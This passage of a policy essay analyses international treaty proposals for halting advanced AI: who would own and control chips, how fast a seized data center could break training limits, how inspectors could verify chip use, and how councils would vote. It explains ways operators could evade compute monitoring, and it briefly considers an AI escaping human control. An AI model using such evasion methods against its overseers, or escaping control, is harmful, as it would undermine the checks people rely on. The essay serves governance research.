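Two other proposals leave the chips in private ownership but differ on who controls them. The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues could give control to an authority, through chips that need a license to keep working. Plan A would leave control with the companies that run the licensed data centers, subject to American and Chinese audits.

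### A laboratory with a monopoly

Some of the earlier proposals would have an international body build advanced AI, as the 1946 Authority would have made bomb material. The treaty by Miotti and Wasil adopts part of this idea. Owners would keep their chips, but a future agency would verify compliance and also research how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the cap on training if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until then, the cap would apply to all civilian and military development, with no exception in the treaty text for the agency.

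The policy paper *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Nobody could develop AI above the cap "except within MAGIC". A fuller proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), describes the consortium as "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Its staff would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network.

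Below the cap, MAGIC or a regulator it certified would supervise the larger projects, and small ones would be free of control. This closely resembles the 1946 division of atomic work into reserved, licensed and free activities. But the Authority would also have owned the ore and the plants, so nobody else would have had the means to make a bomb. MAGIC would have a monopoly on an activity, but companies would keep chips that could perform it. This is rather as if private firms in 1946 had kept their separation plants and promised to make only reactor fuel. Inspectors would still have to watch all those companies.

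*A Narrow Path* also includes a joint research body, GUARD. Comments on the plan compare it to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors. They also question whether the company that runs the chips should control the shutdown switch, since it would lose money by shutting down a dangerous model and may hesitate. One commenter suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The commenter then concluded that the plan was already meant to work in a similar way, and that companies would hold the switch only until chips with built-in controls were widespread.

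### Should any laboratory be exempt?

A reader of Miotti and Wasil's treaty called it a very bad idea to exempt MAGIC, the treaty's international consortium, from the cap. The reader argued that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AI above it safely, whether they work for an international consortium, OpenAI or the US military. An AI that escapes control would be equally dangerous whoever built it. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is safe, the reader said, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. The reader also thought people could accept a ban with no exceptions, but not one that reserved the dangerous work for a supposedly more responsible group.

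*Taking control* replies that MAGIC's researchers would not be in a race, because the cap would hold back everyone else. They would study how to control powerful AI, and would build it only after they and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* likewise argues that a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to manage the risks. It tentatively favors an international project, but lists concentration of power and reduced innovation as possible drawbacks.

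The reply answers part of the objection, because a developer without rivals can wait without falling behind. But it assumes people will be able to recognize evidence of safety. *Taking control* itself criticizes AI companies' voluntary safety policies because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them. By that standard, MAGIC might have to wait many years before building anything above the cap. During those years, an institution created to build advanced AI would have a large say in deciding when it was safe to do so.

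Scher and colleagues side with the critic for now because they think no regulator or international body knows how to give advanced AI human values. But they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so they disagree with MAGIC's supporters partly about timing. It seems safer to solve more of the technical problem before creating the laboratory.

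An exempt laboratory would also make the chips harder to control. Its data center would be the only place where a very large training run was legal, and it would have to be in some country. If that country's government seized the data center, it would get the chips and probably the world's most advanced models.

### An organization that controls the chips

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, or IOCCR, comes closer to the 1946 plan. The IOCCR would gather most of the computing power used for frontier AI, including inference, into one or a very few sites, starting with the largest existing training centers. It would supervise all AI research above a computing threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. States would use the resulting models on chips that the IOCCR tracked, possibly under quotas based on population and need. They would regain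 control of more chips as conditions stabilized.

Legal ownership would matter little under this arrangement, because the IOCCR could cut off a state's access to models or chips whoever owned them. Member states would also hold keys, which a large enough minority of them could use to switch off chips remotely. The data centers would be far from cities so that a state could bomb them, as a last resort, with fewer casualties.

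Gathering the chips in a few sites is the opposite of the 1946 plan, which would have spread atomic plants among several countries. A host government that seized a site might take much of the world's frontier computing power at once, and the other members would then depend on the remote switches or on bombing to stop it. But inspectors would have very few places to watch, and countries would have less reason to race one another.

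The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, also looks back to 1946 for a model of strong international control. Baruch himself would have accepted managerial control instead of ownership, so the group's name doesn't show whether it favors international ownership.

The table applies the five questions to the main proposals.

| | Book treaty and MIRI agreement | Plan A | MAGIC | IOCCR |
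|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Present owners | Companies | Present owners, apart from MAGIC's own chips | Of little importance, since the IOCCR controls access |
| Operation | Owners or data center companies, under monitoring | Companies, at licensed sites | Owners below the cap, MAGIC above it | The IOCCR for frontier work, with states as users |
| Keys | Owners, with possible remote shutdown by the council in the MIRI agreement | Companies, with audits by both governments | Owners, with an emergency "kill switch" for regulators | The IOCCR, with separate off-switches for member states |
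| Forbidden to nations | Large training runs, undeclared clusters, some AI research | Training above the shared ceiling, large clusters outside licensed sites | Developing AI above the cap | Frontier AI research outside IOCCR supervision |
| Body builds advanced AI | No | No | Yes, once it has evidence of safety | Yes |

By this test, the two 2025 drafts and Plan A follow the safeguards model, though remote shutdown would give the MIRI agreement an element of custody. MAGIC combines an international laboratory with safeguards on everyone else's chips. Only the IOCCR would take day-to-day control of most frontier chips away from states and companies.

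The 2025 drafts borrow an important feature of the 1946 plan by making an undeclared cluster above the limit a violation in itself, as a private uranium mine would have been. This advantage is lost inside a declared facility, where the chips are lawful and only their use can break the rules.

### What a seized data center could do

Suppose a government takes over a declared data center with 100,000 H100s, expels the inspectors and starts training a model. If the chips use 16-bit numbers and achieve half their full speed, together they do

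100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The table shows how soon the run would pass various marks.

| Total computation | Time | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 34 minutes | The drafts' limit on post-training |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.6 hours | The drafts' limit on training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 days | A mark first passed by GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 days | California's threshold for a frontier model |
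| 10²⁷ FLOP | 234 days | Roughly the largest runs of late 2026 |

Using 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues do in their estimates, would halve these times. A government could also seize more than one site. A million H100s working together at the same efficiency would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days.

These times show how quickly a government could break the limits, but building superintelligence might take longer. A model trained for six hours might be ordinary even by 2025 standards. If superintelligence took 10²⁸ FLOP, 100,000 H100s would need more than six years to train it, or a weekend if better algorithms had cut the requirement to 10²⁵. Nobody knows the true figure, so the breakout time a treaty would provide is also unknown.

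Some practical obstacles would slow the government down. The MIRI agreement lets the technical body restrict the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones, and engineers would have to replace those connections first. They would also need training data and working code. A government that had planned the seizure could have all of this ready.

Even so, the margins are much shorter than the year or more that Barnard and colleagues expected after the seizure of an atomic plant. The 23 days needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP are closer to the IAEA's estimates for turning plutonium compounds or used reactor fuel into bomb parts.

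### Does the 1946 argument apply?

The consultants of 1946 distrusted nationally owned plants, even inspected ones, mainly because a country close to a bomb makes its rivals suspicious. If only breakout time mattered, this argument would apply even more strongly to chips.

But a training run is easier to stop than a diversion of plutonium. A thief can take the plutonium away and hide it, whereas the run has to stay in the same building and draw tens of megawatts of power until it ends. Other governments would know where the building was and could cut off its power or destroy its chips. Scher and colleagues count this among the benefits of consolidation. Once the run finished, though, the government could copy the weights and send them anywhere, so the others would have to act within days or weeks.

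The motives also differ. In 1946 every government knew that a bomb would be useful to its owner. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign such an agreement only if they believe something close to this. But the belief would have to last for decades and survive changes of leadership in several countries. If one government began to think it could control superintelligence, or suspected that a rival thought so, the suspicion that worried the consultants would return.

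International ownership alone would not stop soldiers from seizing the 100,000 chips, and the training run would take just as long. The consultants admitted that their Authority could not defend its plants, and a treaty body would be no better able to defend a data center. An international staff might manage to disable the chips before leaving, which would be more useful than legal title.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist may make breakout time too short. They accept the risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that "strong verification tools accompanied by political will for enforcement" would stop a rogue state. They also argue that, since governments can track chips and check their use, longer breakout times do not clearly justify shutting the chips off.

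That last argument is weak against an open seizure. Through tracking and monitoring, other governments would know at once that something was wrong, but they would not gain any time to respond. The arrangement's safety therefore depends mostly on whether they would act quickly against a country that might have nuclear weapons.

### Destroying the chips, switching them off or sharing the keys

Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. That would be comparable to the margins of 1946 or better, provided algorithms didn't improve much in the meantime. But people would lose nearly everything they now do with large AI models. Destruction is also hard to reverse, so each side would have to trust the other's inventory.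 A country that had hidden 1% of its chips would have an advantage its rivals could not quickly match.

Keeping the chips but leaving them powered off would avoid that problem, because a country that discovered cheating could restart its own. It would also simplify inspection, since any use of the chips would be a violation and inspectors would not need to work out what a running chip was doing. But people would lose the same services as if the chips had been destroyed. Breakout would be delayed only by the time it took to restore power, which might be a small obstacle for a government that intended to seize the site anyway. Switching the chips off makes most sense as a temporary measure, which is how the MIRI agreement uses it.

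International custody would try to keep the chips useful while making them hard to seize. In their commentary on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention three forms of it that their draft leaves out:

- "killswitches" with which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters;
- locks in new chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working;
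- data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner left the agreement.

The locks have an advantage over the killswitches in a seizure, because a government that controls the building can try to block the signal a killswitch needs, while a chip that needs a fresh license stops working if none arrives. Both would have to withstand engineers with physical access to the chips and plenty of time. The estimate of two to five years for secure controls assumes that a state would tamper secretly and suffer major consequences if caught. A government that has openly seized a data center has already accepted those consequences, so locks strong enough to stop it could take longer to develop.

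Third-country sites, which Plan A would also use, depend less on unproven technology, but the host could seize the chips. A small host without many AI researchers might have little use for them, but a powerful neighbor or ally could pressure it. The host could also cut off the owner during an unrelated dispute, as could any country that held a killswitch or a vote on licenses.

Governments faced a similar choice in the plutonium storage talks of 1978 to 1982, when they could not agree on whether the IAEA might refuse to return material a country had deposited. Chips would be a harder case because their owners use them continuously and would feel an interruption at once. Custody of all chips therefore looks unlikely at the start of a treaty, but custody of the few largest data centers would be easier to negotiate and would cover the sites where a seizure would be most dangerous.

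## Checking what the chips are doing

Custody of the largest data centers might stop a government from seizing them, but it would not show whether their operators were secretly training a new model. Article VII of both 2025 drafts therefore requires states to accept continuous on-site checks of chip use. Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish inference on existing models, which the drafts allow, from large-scale training, which they ban.

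Some industries already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. The IAEA also has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But a server looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering questions, so inspectors at data centers would also need measurements, records or limits on what the chips can do.

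Two studies from July 2025 examined the options in detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers would learn to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.

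### Telling training from inference

| Method | What it offers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Evidence that nobody has added, removed or rewired chips | The software on the chips |
| Power and heat measurements | Signs of how hard the chips are working, and of training | Training that the operator disguises or mixes with other work |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between machines | Work inside one machine, or encrypted data |
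| Re-running declared work | A test of whether the operator described a job truthfully | Jobs the operator didn't declare |
| Slow connections between chips | A physical obstacle to large training runs | Training methods that need little communication |
| Security features in the chips | The most direct record of what code ran | Tampering that exploits a flaw in the chip |
| Verified power-off | Near certainty that the chips are idle | Very little, but people lose all use of the chips |

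Slow connections between groups of chips hinder training while still allowing inference, because training requires far more communication. When thousands of chips train a model together, each typically processes part of the data, and they repeatedly exchange their calculated changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, one full exchange is about 2 terabytes. A link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the drafts treat machines as one cluster, would take about 11 minutes to carry it. In a run with 10,000 exchanges, communication alone would take 74 days. Inference needs fast connections only within a small group of chips.

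Developers can get around this by compressing the exchanges or making fewer of them. Reinforcement learning is also hard to block because the chips spend much of their time generating practice answers, which is inference.

Power meters can help identify training, which often alternates between calculation and communication in a regular rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network and chip-use data. That accuracy would not be enough on its own, because a system that screened a million jobs a day would misclassify 50,000 of them.

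Re-running works more like an audit. The operator declares each job, and inspectors repeat random pieces of it on chips they trust to see whether they get roughly the same result. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might report results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests. They would also have to check that no jobs were missing from the list, by comparing the computation in the declared jobs with the total estimated from power meter readings. This comparison resembles the IAEA's material accounting, and measurement error limits both.

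Some chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have current security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. A feature called confidential computing seals off a program and its data while proving which code is running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what chips are doing, but doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this type in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

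### Inspection and secrecy

To re-run a job, inspectors need the code, the data and often the model's weights. These are trade secrets, and the data may include users' private conversations or military plans. A rival government that copied the weights would get the model without training it. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

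Engineers hope to reduce the conflict with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps that hash everything entering or leaving a cluster of chips. A related design from MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*) would work as follows:

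1. Taps on the cables hash the data and send inspectors only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the operator loads the matching data into computers with no outside connection.
4. Those computers confirm that the data fits the earlier hashes, check whether the work was legal, and release only an answer whose format both sides agreed in advance.

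The operator can't rewrite the records, and no confidential data leaves the site. Harack and colleagues would run the checks in a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together.

Sampling would keep the cost down, but it would miss any work that bypassed the taps. If inspectors check a fraction *s* of the records, and a forbidden run leaves *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Checking one record in a thousand would catch a run that left 5,000 records more than 99% of the time, but one that left 100 records only about 10% of the time.

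A software bug or a cosmic ray could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch would not prove cheating. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every glitch as cheating, while a cheater could take advantage if inspectors routinely excused them. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya leaves the details open.

Military data centers are the hardest to check, and the MIRI agreement would limit foreign inspectors' access to them. Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centers built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the military moved them to secret locations.

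### What existing hardware allows

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They expected new security features in chips to take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Separate devices such as network taps might take only months to design, build and deploy, though the researchers acknowledged many unanswered questions about their cost and difficulty at scale.

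Baker and colleagues also thought that states could eventually verify compliance. They described six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three, which rely on people and intelligence, could start with little preparation. Operators could probably evade the first three until engineers improved them substantially. To keep the margin of error small, inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

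This optimism applies only partly to the 2025 drafts. Baker and colleagues considered uses of thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s could reach the drafts' threshold for banned training in 12 days. A monitoring system could therefore meet the RAND paper's goal and still miss many training runs that the drafts prohibit.

### The technology in late 2026

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it doing permitted work. Software that had learned only from those recordings then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recordings, the software can learn to accept training as normal. It would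 then miss violations without any sign of failure.

Measuring the amount of hidden computation is harder than noticing training. The energy an operation takes depends on things the operator controls, such as number formats and voltage, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work this could allow on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell as low as 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied.

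That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a data center with 100,000 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The operator would also have to hide the traffic between the chips, so combining power readings with network taps should make cheating harder.

Companies have begun small pilots. The hardware firm Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and re-runs work, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where an independent team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first setup of two servers with eight H100s each. The total of 16 chips is the largest cluster size that the 2025 drafts would leave unmonitored.

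The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judged in August 2026 that none of these technologies was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. It proposed that a consortium of government and industry build a "fully verifiable data center" to show that the separate devices work together on the most advanced AI workloads at an acceptable cost, while intelligence agencies look for ways to evade them. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects. It also proposed a contest in which teams would make mock agreements about their own small clusters. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would be a tougher test than most laboratory experiments because the cheaters could adapt.

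IFP wants the option of targeted limits on AI research rather than a general halt. It warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI could in practice mean pausing it. The drafts' power-off rule could have a similar effect. Resident inspectors and slow cables might be enough for some data centers today, but a strict treaty body would probably have to shut down many others until verification technology improved. Governments that joined to keep using existing AI might find they could use much less of it than they expected.

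Even mature devices might not detect forbidden inference. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. Power readings may not distinguish forbidden inference from permitted inference, so inspectors would have to examine the content of the model's work, which would worsen the conflict with secrecy.

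### Challenge inspections

Monitors in declared data centers can't detect chips kept elsewhere. Both drafts therefore provide for challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned those weapons since 1997.

| | Book treaty | MIRI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A majority of the council | Consensus of the council | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours |
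| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
| Yearly limit | 20 per country, which the council can change | 20 per country, which the council can change | None |

The convention makes an inspection easier to start, because opponents must gather votes to stop it, but the drafts would get inspectors inside sooner. While the inspectors wait, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Under both drafts, the inspected country and the one that requested the inspection would each have to approve the inspectors. The parties would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to avoid delay.

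The precedent is weaker than it looks because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The convention shows that states will accept such a rule on paper, but not how they would behave when inspectors arrived.

A day's warning gives a government enough time to erase a model but probably not to remove a large data center unnoticed. Challenge inspections would therefore work best against undeclared clusters, where the chips themselves prove the violation. If a government scattered 200,000 chips among 2,000 sites, twenty visits would reach only 1% of them, so inspectors would depend on good intelligence about where to look.

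### Checks on researchers

Inspectors also need to know whether anyone is doing banned research, much of which leaves little physical trace. Under Article IX of both drafts, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields, explain the limits to them and punish violations.

The book treaty's agency would interview researchers and supply the auditors for high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would do both, and a researcher's own government could observe an interview to prevent misconduct. The observer would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but few people would admit to working on a secret state project in front of an official from their own government.

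Whistleblower protection is meant to let employees, contractors, officials and suppliers report violations anonymously. Governments would be barred from retaliating against them or their families, confidentiality contracts would not bind them, and other countries would have to offer them asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards give informants no such protection. They also consider paying informants, but acknowledge that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

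These measures work better against large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% in a team of 200, but 5% in a team of five. A government could also choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues therefore consider the effectiveness of interviews and whistleblowing unclear, and Harack and colleagues advise against making an agreement depend on personnel checks alone.

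Scher and colleagues also suggest rewards. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. A similar program could support AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty. It would probably be cheaper than watching them, and the researchers would resent it less.

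### Could governments abuse these powers?

A government that gathers AI chips, monitors training and keeps records on researchers could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider it smaller than the risk from a company's superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. They add that governments already conduct extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also say that narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency could limit abuse.

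The comparison with a company's superintelligence assumes that somebody could control it, which Scher and colleagues doubt. If they are right, the better defense of monitoring is that it might prevent human extinction. But people who see little danger of extinction can reasonably object to giving governments new powers now.

The proposed safeguards would also restrain foreign inspectors more than a country's own police. An authoritarian government could obey every international rule about confidential data while using its new research agency to intimidate scientists at home, and asylum would help only the scientists who managed to leave.

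Baker and colleagues would reduce the danger by monitoring only large-scale computing and by requiring several parties to approve any use of the monitoring technology for enforcement. The 2025 drafts would extend checks much further, to clusters of 17 chips and to individual researchers. Checks on large data centers mostly affect companies, so dropping the checks on researchers would remove much of the threat to personal freedom. But it would also make the limits on research harder to enforce, and the limits on chips depend on those.

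## Who decides: councils, votes and vetoes

The two 2025 drafts share most of their text but differ on who would send inspectors and who would adjust the limits they check as algorithms improve. The book treaty would have a council of 15 states decide by majority vote, with no vetoes. The MIRI agreement, published about two months later, would leave these decisions to the United States and China, which would both have to agree.

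### The bodies side by side

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three parts. A conference of all member states, each with one vote, would set general policy, adopt the budget and elect ten members of an Executive Council. The council would make most of the important decisions, including whether to inspect a suspicious site. A technical secretariat under a director-general would employ the inspectors and propose changes to the limits.

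The council resembles the UN Security Council. Five seats belong to the Security Council's permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and the other ten members serve two-year terms. But no member has a veto. In 1946 Baruch asked the great powers to give up their veto over punishments, and under the book treaty they would have no veto on almost every decision.

The MIRI agreement's council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. The technical body's decisions stand unless one of the two countries vetoes them. The agreement has no conference with voting powers.

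| | Book treaty | MIRI agreement | IOCCR | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Five permanent members and ten elected ones | The US and China, which may admit others | An executive that member states appoint | A board of 35 states |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus | The executive decides, but penalties need a vote | Majority |
| Higher bar | Two-thirds for exemptions and the director-general | None | Harsher penalties need broader support | Two-thirds for the budget |
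| Who can block | No single state | Either country | A large minority can halt AI development | No single state |

Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", by which they must mean the IAEA's board, but it resembles that board only slightly. Each year the outgoing IAEA board picks 13 members of the next one, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22. No country has a veto. The book treaty's council is much more like the IAEA board.

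The proposed compute organization, the IOCCR, borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951. They put their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that could make many decisions without asking each government. The IOCCR's executive would have similar freedom, but a parliament could dismiss it. A large minority of member states could also vote to pause AI development against the executive's wishes. For the remote off-switches, the suggested threshold is about 30% of members, though it could be set above half.

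This makes it easier to stop AI development than to continue it, which suits a technology that might cause irreversible harm. It would also let countries with hardly any chips switch off the chips of countries with millions, and the United States and China would have little reason to accept that.

### Why the second draft dropped majority voting

Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect "geopolitical realities". No agreement would work without the United States and China, and the two would have outsized influence whatever its terms. Other powerful countries would join only if membership served their interests, so Scher and colleagues leave the allocation of council seats among them to negotiation. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier if few governments have to approve each change.

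The argument that small councils act faster assumes that they decide by consensus. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible change. If every member has a veto, the change would pass 81% of the time in a council of two, 59% of the time in a council of five, and only 21% of the time in a council of 15. But a majority of 15 such members would almost always approve it, so a council that votes by majority can be large and still act quickly.

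The argument about power is stronger, because the book treaty would let eight other governments decide how American and Chinese data centers operate. It would also base each state's contribution on the UN's scale, under which the United States and China together pay about 42% of the regular budget. They might pay a similar share of the new agency's costs while having two of the 15 council votes. Under the MIRI agreement, the council members would both fund the budget and make the decisions.

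The change also affects who receives information. The book treaty's agency would employ its own inspectors and keep information about lawful training runs confidential, even from member states. The technical body in the MIRI agreement would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, a right no other member would have.

The American and Chinese inspectors who approve monitored training runs could also reject a run or demand changes to it in any member country, and the draft doesn't require them to give a reason. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a lawful model would therefore need permission from two foreign governments. This arrangement is simple and gives both powers strong assurance, but other countries would have to accept a dependence that the United States and China would not accept themselves.

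### Raising the training limit

Suppose that, some years into a treaty, several governments want to raise the limit on training runs tenfold to help medical research.

Under the book treaty, the director-general would have to propose the change. The council would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of the members present and voting. That is eight votes if everyone attends, but the council needs only ten members present, so six votes could be enough. The change could pass even if all five permanent members voted against it.

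An exemption for medical research alone would need ten votes, a two-thirds majority of the council. Loosening the limit for everyone would be easier than exempting one safe use, which is probably not what the drafters intended. The director-general could still prevent an increase in the limit by declining to propose it. A very large increase might also count as a change to the treaty's purpose, which would require every member's consent.

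Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body could raise the limit unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Other countries would have no vote. Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus would protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it.

A veto can block increases in the limits, but it can also block cuts, which a treaty would probably need more often. Better algorithms make a fixed limit looser every year, so a government could get a looser limit by vetoing cuts. Both drafts let the director-general change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A majority could approve it under the book treaty, while one veto would end it under the MIRI agreement. Neither draft addresses whether the director-general could reissue the change on day 31.

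A better rule might let either of the two powers tighten a limit alone but require both to agree to loosen it. Either country could abuse this right, but a tighter limit would also bind the country that imposed it.

The treaty by Miotti and Wasil has no voting rule for its yearly review of the limits and leaves adjusting them to a future agency. It would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so the first members might go years without an agreed way to settle a dispute over the limits. Its only provision for disputes is that members resolve them through negotiation or other peaceful means.

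### Inspecting a site in a powerful country

Suppose an informant reports 2,000 undeclared H100s in Russia. Under the book treaty, eight council members could order an inspection. Russia would have a vote but couldn't block the decision. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could order the inspection together, and Russia would have no vote.

If the chips were in China, the book treaty would still require eight votes for an inspection, but the MIRI agreement would require China's consent. The MIRI agreement would thus give only the two countries best able to build superintelligence a right to block inspections of their own territory.

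Under the book treaty, a majority can order an inspection, but the inspected country must approve the individual inspectors, and the draft has no rule for a government that rejects all of them. A majority could order a visit to a Chinese site, and a dispute over who should go could then delay it for weeks.

Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese governments to keep gathering their own intelligence and to use it alongside the technical body's data. If American satellites had spotted the site and China vetoed an inspection, the veto would give American officials more reason to suspect a violation. But they would have to decide what to do without evidence from inside the building, and other countries might not believe them.

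A majority of the IAEA's board can issue an official finding, which carries more weight than one government's accusation, but it can't make a country admit inspectors. After North Korea refused to let inspectors visit suspected waste sites, the board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993 over China's objection. The Security Council, where China has a veto, urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea still didn't let the inspectors in.

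The same veto would apply sooner under Miotti and Wasil's treaty. Members would report suspected violations to the Security Council and would negotiate rules for independent investigators later. Any permanent member could therefore veto a Security Council demand concerning its own site.

### Removing the director-general

Both drafts would give the director-general unusual powers. Besides changing limits in an emergency, the director-general could create or close the agency's technical divisions, and could publish confidential details about AI models if that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Governments would eventually disagree about how a director-general had used these powers.

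Both drafts give the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, and let the council end it early. Under the book treaty, dismissal requires a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if all 15 members count. Six members could then block a dismissal. The permanent members would have only five votes, so they could neither block a dismissal nor carry one without votes from other members.

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would both have to agree to dismiss the director-general. China could therefore keep in office a director-general whom the United States distrusted, but the United States could veto that person's decisions and refuse a second term. If the two countries then failed to agree on a successor, the post could stay empty, because the draft does not provide for an acting head. While the post was empty, nobody could change limits in an emergency.

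Governments do fight over such posts. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The 48 votes were well over two-thirds of the yes and no votes, but well under two-thirds of the member states present. The book treaty doesn't specify how to count abstentions when the council votes on a director-general, so a similar vote could end in a dispute about whether the director-general was still in office.

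### Changing the voting rules

The book treaty's numbers are easy to change, but changing its voting rules takes an amendment that every member accepts. Any member may propose an amendment, and the members will consider it if a third of them agree to. If the council recommends the amendment, members who stay silent for 90 days are counted as accepting it, but a single objection still defeats it.

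Even the smallest member could therefore veto amendments, while the United States could not veto ordinary council decisions. This would stop a temporary majority from voting itself more power, but it could also leave members stuck with an arrangement that no longer worked. If the United States refused to stay without a veto, any other country could block the change, even if all the rest preferred a treaty with an American veto to one without the United States.

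Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could amend the text by themselves. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and make suggestions, which the council would not have to adopt. They would join without knowing what rules they might later have to follow. Under the IAEA's Statute, an amendment takes effect for all members once two-thirds have accepted it. An AI treaty could combine that rule with a requirement that the United States and China both accept the change. Each would keep its veto, but the two could not rewrite the treaty without wide support.

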